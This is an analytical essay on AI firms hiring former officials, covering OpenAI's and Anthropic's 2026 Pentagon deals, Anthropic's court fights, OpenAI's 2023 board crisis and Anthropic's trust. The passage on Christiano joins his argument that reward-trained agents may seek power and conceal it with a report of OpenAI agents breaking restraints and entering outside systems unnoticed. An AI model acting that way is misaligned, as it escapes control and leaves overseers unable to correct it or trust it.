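Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then quietly removed those words, and a week later it was reported to be working on software for the Pentagon (Lazzaro, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, 2024). Its vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, confirmed that the work concerned cybersecurity, according to matt728243 in *The Supply Side*. OpenAI said in a statement, later quoted by The Washington Times (2025), that its policy still barred people from using its tools to develop weapons, harm others or carry out communications surveillance, but that some national security uses fitted its mission.

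Katrina Mulligan could have argued for the policy change from inside OpenAI only if she joined before it. ClearanceJobs, reporting on a talk she gave, implies that she joined in mid-2023. *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*, an investigation of the company's defence hiring, dates her arrival to February 2024, a month after the change. Claw Times and *The Supply Side* give the same month, though all three may rest on the same research, and The Washington Times also reports that she joined in 2024. February 2024 is much more likely, because it comes from explicit lists of hires, while the mid-2023 date is inferred from a conference talk. But recruiting a senior official usually takes more than a month, so OpenAI may well have been talking to her when it rewrote the policy.

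Katrina Mulligan had spent more than 15 years in the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council. Her last government post was chief of staff to the Army Secretary, and she had earlier been acting head of national security at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, according to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*. Under President Obama she had also worked on the White House's media response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), and surveillance later became the most awkward subject of her new job.

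General Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as evidence of its commitment to safety and security. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) likewise linked it to the company's efforts to convince sceptics that its models would be safe, which suggests that OpenAI wanted Nakasone partly for his reputation.

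OpenAI hired more people with national security backgrounds, including Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz in August. In October it hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir as chief information security officer. Sasha Baker had been the Pentagon's acting policy chief, and before that an official at the National Security Council and an adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*. She joined OpenAI as a senior adviser on partnerships between government and business, according to Dickey Center's *Sasha Baker '05*, and later became its head of national security policy.

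OpenAI won its frontier AI contract with the Pentagon in mid-June 2025, about 17 months after it dropped its ban on military use. News reports valued the contract at $200 million, but that is the maximum. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million by March 2026.

Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts that summer with the same ceiling as OpenAI's. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to brief officials on their models, comment on the Pentagon's AI plans and join it in simulations. In return they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. Anthropic had therefore accepted a close working relationship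 with the military before its dispute began.

### The same demand, two answers

Anthropic entered the 2026 talks in a strong position. According to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026), it was the only large commercial AI developer whose models the Pentagon had approved for use, through a partnership with Palantir. In negotiations over wider use on classified networks, Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product is used for.

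On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He later called the deal "definitely rushed", but three weeks earlier, on 6 February, OpenAI and the government had signed a document that appears to accept an expanded contract, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

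One version of that contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI told The Intercept, which is suing the company over copyright, that this was a Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, its negotiators resisted at least one Pentagon demand.

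The published terms and Anthropic's position compare as follows.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI signed on 27 February | What the amendment of 2 March added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Nothing |
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
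| Intelligence agencies | No objection to lawful foreign intelligence work | No exclusion in the published wording | The NSA and similar Pentagon agencies would need a new agreement |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) named the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract because it would run the models only in the cloud, and so not on drones, keep control of its own safety systems, and have staff with security clearances monitor how the military used the models.

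The companies therefore disagreed less about the limits than about how to guarantee them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted wording tied to existing law and Pentagon policy and relied on its technical controls for further protection. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing OpenAI had published would stop the Pentagon from changing those policies. OpenAI maintained that the contract held the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing. The published extract gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but refers to the directives on intelligence work only as "applicable", so Jain's concern could still apply to them.

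### What Baker and Mulligan did

Baker and Mulligan spoke alongside Altman at a staff meeting on the afternoon of 27 February, before he announced the deal. Goldman, relying on an attendee and a written summary, reports that one of the two blamed Anthropic's breakdown with the government on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through blog posts. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for OpenAI's leadership, and that national security officers say they "can't do their jobs" without it. Goldman does not say who made that remark.

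Mulligan then became the main person after Altman to explain the contract's limits publicly. She told her colleague Noam Brown, a researcher, that it did not cover work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs most of what the CIA and NSA do. Brown shared this on social media. Jain replied that the exclusion narrowed the problem without solving it, because the military's own activities fall under Title 10 instead and can involve very similar data analysis.

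Some of Mulligan's answers made matters worse. When a member of the public asked on X whether the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to analyse commercially available data in bulk, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." But The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and that its lawyers had approved the practice. Mulligan had promised to explain the terms more fully, but told another critic that she was not obliged to share contract language. She also wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

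By then OpenAI was changing the contract. After critics complained that the deal still permitted mass surveillance, Altman himself approached the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company announced the new wording on 2 March. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Mulligan, it excluded the NSA and two other defence intelligence agencies unless the parties modified the contract again. The Information reported that she, Altman and the AI safety researcher Boaz Barak tried to reassure worried employees.

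Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned a few days later. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public (2026). She said her objection was about process, praised Altman and the team, and accepted that AI has an important role in national security.

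In April Baker told a conference that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to train a generation of staff to keep applying "appropriate human judgment" when they use AI. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI*, she noted that this was the Pentagon's own phrase. Anthropic's ban would have put a firm limit on autonomous weapons, whereas the word "appropriate" lets the military decide how much human judgment a situation needs. Baker also described taking OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain how the technology works, and said no language model, including OpenAI's own, was foolproof.

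This evidence shows that the two women defended the agreement and explained it to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence of who wrote it. In UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), Mulligan said that on a given day she might be designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Pentagon or negotiating terms. She therefore very probably contributed to the wording, though no published document links her to a particular clause.

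### Anthropic's officials and its refusal

Anthropic had comparable people, including the former Biden officials Tarun Chhabra and Joel Meyer and the defence and intelligence veterans on its advisory council. According to the Chinese-language website yangbenwai, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, became an adviser to OpenAI, and his successor in that job, Dave Luber, joined an outside advisory council at Anthropic.

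Anthropic had also collaborated with the CIA since at least late 2023, according to Poulson. The day before the break with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. American forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

Chhabra's advice during the negotiations is not public. His position was the more revealing one because helping the Pentagon conflicted with helping the company at Anthropic, as in the invented case of Ruth Keller, while at OpenAI both meant signing. Anthropic kept its restrictions, whatever its former officials recommended.

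### The designation in the courts

The government acted against Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to fight in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August, upholding four of its five claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim." She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if asked.

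The other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require malicious intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates. The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that it had responded to the failure of the negotiations and not to Anthropic's public criticism.

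The Washington judges gave heavy weight to an earlier incident in which an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission. This alarmed the Pentagon and the contractor supplying the software, who feared that Anthropic might switch it off during an operation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Someone who has worked in a combat command could have predicted how officers would interpret such concerns, so either nobody with that experience advised the executive or the executive raised them anyway.

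The split ruling leaves one set of restrictions in force. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in The National Law Review, advised that contractors must keep treating the surviving order as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed in support of the Pentagon in November, and the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). On 20 November the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

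On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's under secretary Emil Michael said that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He objected that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Did the hires make the difference?

Former officials probably did not prompt OpenAI's first move towards military work, since the company lifted its ban and had Pentagon projects under way before Mulligan arrived. They may have influenced the later steps. In January 2024 OpenAI still ruled out communications surveillance and weapons development, but two years later it accepted "all lawful purposes" with exceptions. This was a bigger change than lifting the ban, and Mulligan was at the company for nearly all of that period and Baker for much of it.

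Another explanation is that the strategy came first and OpenAI hired people to carry it out. This fits the order of events better and matches Emery and Faccio's finding that contracts tended to rise before the official arrived. The recruits of 2024 had the skills a company needs once it has decided to sell to the military. Nakasone's appointment fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI said it wanted him for cybersecurity, and it had good reason to worry about theft of its models.

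The remaining possibility is that Altman and Amodei made the decisions, and the former officials they employed defended or adapted to them. Altman announced the agreement, approached the under secretary when it needed changing and told employees that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have the final say over how the military used the models. Amodei set out Anthropic's refusal in his own name, and the Pentagon directed its anger at him. The companies employed similar former officials but gave opposite answers, so employing such people can't have decided the outcome.

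Google and xAI also reached agreements with the Pentagon for classified networks. Of the four companies with contracts, only Anthropic refused. OpenAI's hiring isn't needed to explain its decision to sign, since companies with different staff did the same. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, which is a simpler explanation for its refusal than the former officials it employs.

A comparison of two companies can't rule out other causes. Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion by March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites, so it could afford to lose a contract worth at most $200 million. OpenAI had an opening only because Anthropic had just lost its place. Each company may also have chosen officials who already shared its outlook, a difference that wouldn't show in their CVs. In that case the hires would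 have reinforced the founders' decisions without causing them.

Former officials could still have influenced the terms of OpenAI's agreement, even if they did not decide whether to sign it. The first version relied on existing law to prevent surveillance of Americans and did not rule out buying personal data in bulk, which the Pentagon was known to do. People who had worked in intelligence were well placed to notice that gap. Mulligan's mistaken answer on X suggests she may not have seen it as a gap. The SEC accountants who reviewed their old firms' clients had a similar blind spot. But Mulligan was answering strangers on social media during a public row, and a company spokesperson with no government career might have made the same mistake. Outside critics and OpenAI's own employees pressed the company to correct the agreement.

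Other former officials distrusted the same wording. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he did not believe the Pentagon had really agreed to exclude the NSA. Alan Rozenshtein, once a lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, said that only publishing the contract would settle the question. Carson and Mulligan had both worked for the Army, and their opinions now matched the interests of the organisations they had joined. This fits the theory that people take on the interests of their current post, but the same pattern would appear if people joined organisations whose interests they already shared.

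Drafts of the agreement would be better evidence than public statements, because they would show which restrictions OpenAI's negotiators proposed, which they gave up and who took part in the talks. The government has released some drafts, but in the one dated 27 February it blacked out the whole section on oversight of the system.

### The charge of a bought door

*How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* says OpenAI's 2024 hiring used the revolving door, "a reliable tool of corporate influence", to position the company for defence money. Responsible Statecraft made a similar charge over Nakasone's appointment, linking such moves to conflicts of interest and enormous military contracts. Poulson gives the most specific evidence. Cyber Command, which Nakasone once led, gave OpenAI a $3.5 million contract to train staff to use its AI, more than the Pentagon had yet committed under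 the better-known deal. Poulson asked what OpenAI had done to manage any real or apparent conflict of interest, but received no answer.

OpenAI says the American military needs strong AI models because its adversaries are adopting them, and that it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk. Mulligan says she moved because this decade's most important national security decisions will be made at AI companies. All of this is consistent with OpenAI wanting the business. A company trying to shut out its rival would be unlikely to have asked for the rival to get the same terms, though OpenAI made the request public while it was being heavily criticized for taking Anthropic's place.

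The timing and size of the contracts don't support the idea that companies won them by hiring former officials. All four companies received the same $200 million ceiling in the summer of 2025, although their ties to government varied widely. The Cyber Command contract is tiny compared with a frontier AI company's revenue, and nobody has shown that Nakasone had any part in it. Baker and Mulligan had served Democratic administrations, so their contacts were less useful in a Pentagon run by Hegseth. Trump officials resented Anthropic for hiring Democrats, but OpenAI had hired more of Biden's senior officials and still got its agreement with the Pentagon.

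The critics have a stronger case about secrecy. OpenAI published extracts of the contract and asked the public to trust its description of the rest. Much of that description came from someone who had recently worked for the Pentagon. Her experience helped her explain terms such as Title 50, but it also gave people who doubted that the limits were real a reason to want to read the full contract.

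## Directors and trustees from think tanks and government

Katrina Mulligan could explain OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and probably helped write it, but she had no power to refuse it. Directors and trustees have formal powers that staff lack. People from think tanks and government have served as both directors and trustees, so their record shows what they do when a company can't simply overrule them.

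### What a seat allows

OpenAI has two boards. One runs the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and the other runs OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models. The Foundation chooses the business's directors. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety and security practices across the whole organisation.

The committee began with less authority. According to OpenAI, its job was to make recommendations when the computer scientist Zico Kolter joined it in 2024, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the former NSA director Paul Nakasone. Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI then said that the committee and the full board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Someone in Mulligan's job could only ask for such a delay.

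Anthropic has a single board and, alongside it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh its stated public mission against shareholders' profits. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets its trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The company must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the business. Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

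Trustees can't dismiss anyone who works at the company; they can only choose directors who might. "The LTBT could not remove the CEO or President," a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in December 2023. During the Pentagon dispute, the trustees could have advised Dario Amodei to accept or refuse the military's terms, and they could have changed some of the directors he answered to, but they had no vote on the contract.

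### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and two people with think-tank posts. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was an adjunct scientist at RAND. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped to design this structure to protect the company from commercial pressure.

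That October Toner and two CSET colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It drew on the idea of a "costly signal", a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if they later back down. One example compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a long document on the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the paper argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed the document and seemed to have pushed rivals into cutting corners. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, which the paper treated as a sign of restraint.

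Altman objected to the paper and told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner, The New York Times reported that November. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper. The New Yorker reported that December that Altman then spoke to other directors one by one about replacing her, and that some of them compared notes and concluded he had misrepresented what their colleagues thought. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

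On 17 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Sutskever, who had by then changed sides, left the board along with Toner and McCauley, the two directors from think tanks, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors included Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, who shared some of Altman's optimism about AI, according to Fortune (2023).

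The two sides still disagree about the cause. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors after her paper appeared, to get her off the board.

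OpenAI's account of Altman's dismissal relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the company's summary, published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said at the time that he should have handled his disagreement with a former director "with more grace and care".

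Both accounts describe a loss of trust, but they differ on whether the directors had good reason for it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed Toner's specific complaints.

Later testimony suggests that the paper played a smaller part in Altman's removal. In October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner, so he was not siding with her over the paper.

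Toner's and McCauley's think-tank roles do not explain the vote either. Two of the four votes came from Sutskever, a scientist who had spent years at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, who ran a technology company. Neither had a think-tank background, and nearly all of the written evidence also came from people without one.

Toner's career explains her paper better than her vote. Think-tank scholars expect to publish criticism, including of organisations they know well, while chief executives expect directors to raise it in private. Recusal could not have resolved that clash of expectations, because Altman objected to something she had written, not to a decision she had taken part in.

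During the crisis, executives warned the board that the company might collapse. Toner answered that allowing this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, according to the New York Times and Sutskever's testimony. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, so she was applying the rules of her OpenAI post more literally than the insiders did, though some people took her remark as proof that an outsider did not care about the company. Her answer fits the theory that people adopt the interests of whatever post they hold, and loyalty to CSET is not needed to explain it.

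In November 2023, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little support among the people who could make the decision last. Former officials and scholars usually join a board without ties to the company's engineers or investors. This makes them independent directors in ordinary times, but it left Toner and McCauley with almost nobody inside the company to speak for them.

### Anthropic's answer

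Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them all that it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, answered "Yes, I think we could" when TheWrap asked her whether it could happen at Anthropic.

Anthropic's trustees elected just one of its five directors in December 2023. They gained a majority in April 2026, according to Anthropic, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. A month later Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties on a board that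 the trust was supposed to control.

Anthropic rewrote the arrangement for its November 2026 stock market listing, which raised about $117 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). According to its securities filing, the seven co-founders hold a class of shares with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trustees can elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board's seats, and that the trust's share gives the trustees no financial return.

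The size of that majority depends on one seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that trustees elect three directors on their own and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three more. Trustees nominate the seventh, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve that person's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee.

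If Anthropic's trustees decided that the chief executive was ignoring a catastrophic risk, they could fill their three seats on the seven-member board with people who agreed. They would still need a fourth vote, and the founders would have had a say in choosing the director who cast it. Even if that director sided with the trustees, founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders have a formal way to reverse one.

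A trust like this should be hard to abolish, but it should still be possible to correct, because its trustees answer to no electorate. Anthropic said from the start that the trust was an experiment, and that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. The trust should grow stronger if the founders leave, because their special shares will eventually disappear and the trust's will remain.

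### Who the trustees have been

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with the company. According to Anthropic, they hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time.

| Trustee | Other main post when appointed | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
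| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, a charity | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
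| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

Four of the nine came from think tanks, and three of them were running one. Bernanke is also a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs filled one of two empty seats, and Cuéllar had held the other until he joined the company's staff.

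Matheny left in December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced the trustees. The company said he wanted to prevent any conflict of interest with RAND's policy work. RAND does much research for the US government, which was then writing its first rules for AI companies, and RAND's advice would have looked suspect if its chief executive was helping to choose the board of one of them. Matheny was in his last weeks as a trustee during the crisis at OpenAI, where McCauley, who had a RAND post, was a director. According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's board and Anthropic's leaders talked during the weekend of the crisis about merging the two companies. RAND had connections to both companies, but nothing suggests that it had any part in the talks.

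Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported his appointment and those of four other senior staff. The institute's work included testing models from companies such as Anthropic, so he could hardly have stayed on as a trustee.

Fontaine has kept both of his posts. He previously worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. CNAS, like RAND, publishes research on AI and national security, so the reason Matheny gave for leaving seems to apply to Fontaine too, though less strongly, because RAND works more closely with government.

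Fontaine also belongs to Anthropic's advisory council on national security and the public sector. As a trustee, he is supposed to check whether commercial success is crowding out the company's mission. As a council member, he helps it win government partnerships. The posts are compatible as long as defence work serves the mission, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it does. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, Amodei said he had long believed that democracies must keep the lead in responsible AI development. Fontaine appears to have been selected because his expertise supported a view that Amodei already held.

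The trust has meanwhile lost expertise in AI safety, the subject Anthropic said would most concern it. Christiano was the only trustee who had made a career of AI safety, and no later appointee has a similar background. thezvi concludes from the filing that the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. National security and economics matter to the company's effect on the world, and Bernanke knows more than most people about institutions under stress. But if the directors had to judge whether a new model was likely to deceive its makers, the present trustees would have to rely on others to assess that judgment.

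### Liddell and the White House

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and then a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House. While there, he also directed the American Technology Council, which worked on modernising the government's technology. Anthropic praised his experience of technology, public service and governance.

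The announcement did not say who had chosen Liddell, but the trust almost certainly did. In April Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its seven-member board, which requires at least four. Kreps, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings were known appointees. The fourth had to be Liddell unless the company was counting Daniela Amodei, whom loops lists as a director elected by ordinary shareholders. If the trust did choose Liddell, a body led by the head of a global health charity, and including the head of CNAS, gave the seat to a former Trump official.

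Two weeks after Liddell's appointment, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Relations had been poor since at least October 2025, when David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fearmongering" over an essay about the unpredictability of AI, as the Washington Examiner reported. If Anthropic hoped that a veteran of Trump's first term would protect it, he arrived too late or had too little influence. Anthropic may instead have wanted his knowledge of how new administrations take over, which could help an AI company that expects to deal with many governments. Liddell has worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them. He now sits with Narasimhan on the board's safety and risk committee, where White House contacts are of little use.

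### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the business, OpenAI Group. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and had helped to develop a method that trains models on human judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, spent several months as an Anthropic trustee and went to work for the government.

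Christiano was unusually critical of OpenAI in explaining why he joined its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the company nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

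Christiano argues that companies may soon automate AI research, and that each improvement in the automated researchers would then speed up the next. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, as developers do now, could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing to earn more. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions several in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

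Christiano did not present the appointment as an endorsement, and asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His statement is a costly signal, in the terms of Toner's paper, because he wrote that the company is not on track and would find it embarrassing to stay silent if the committee approved a release he thought dangerous. OpenAI has also taken a risk, because his resignation would harm it more than that of a director with no reputation in AI safety.

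The statement is evidence against the theory that people simply adopt the interests of their latest post, at least on the first day. Christiano has worked on the same problem at two companies, a nonprofit and a government agency, and his strongest attachment may be to alignment research, a profession that no single employer controls. Selection explains the match just as well, because OpenAI knew his views when it chose him, and its safety record was under attack at the time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of its boards, praised his technical judgement and his experience of AI safety in government. A later disagreement between Christiano and OpenAI's executives would be stronger evidence than a statement both sides had time to prepare.

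### The objection to his appointment

Christiano still has a government role as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests the models of OpenAI and its competitors. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that some observers saw his appointment as a possible attempt to influence regulation. It grouped the move with those of Dean Ball, Rishi Sunak, Liddell, Chris Lehane, a former adviser to President Clinton who is now an OpenAI executive, and Matt Clifford, who had joined Anthropic two days after stepping down as chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Academics and policy experts feared that AI companies were hiring away the people future regulation would depend on.

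OpenAI's main answer is a promise, in the footnote to its announcement, that Christiano will recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In his own statement, he does not discuss the risk of influence on regulators, but he does argue for outside checks, shared safety standards and coordination between governments. Someone hired to weaken regulation would be unlikely to have those priorities. A more serious form of the objection doesn't depend on his motives. Even if CAISI's former head of safety testing thinks he can do more good on a company's board, the agency has lost much of his time and expertise.

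Financial News also reported that Christiano and Dario Amodei once shared a home, and that METR, which began as part of the Alignment Research Center, had recently published the first independent findings on OpenAI's hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano therefore has ties to OpenAI, its main rival, its government tester and one of its outside investigators, partly because few people have worked on AI safety for long. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few experts to choose from.

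### What recusal can and cannot prevent

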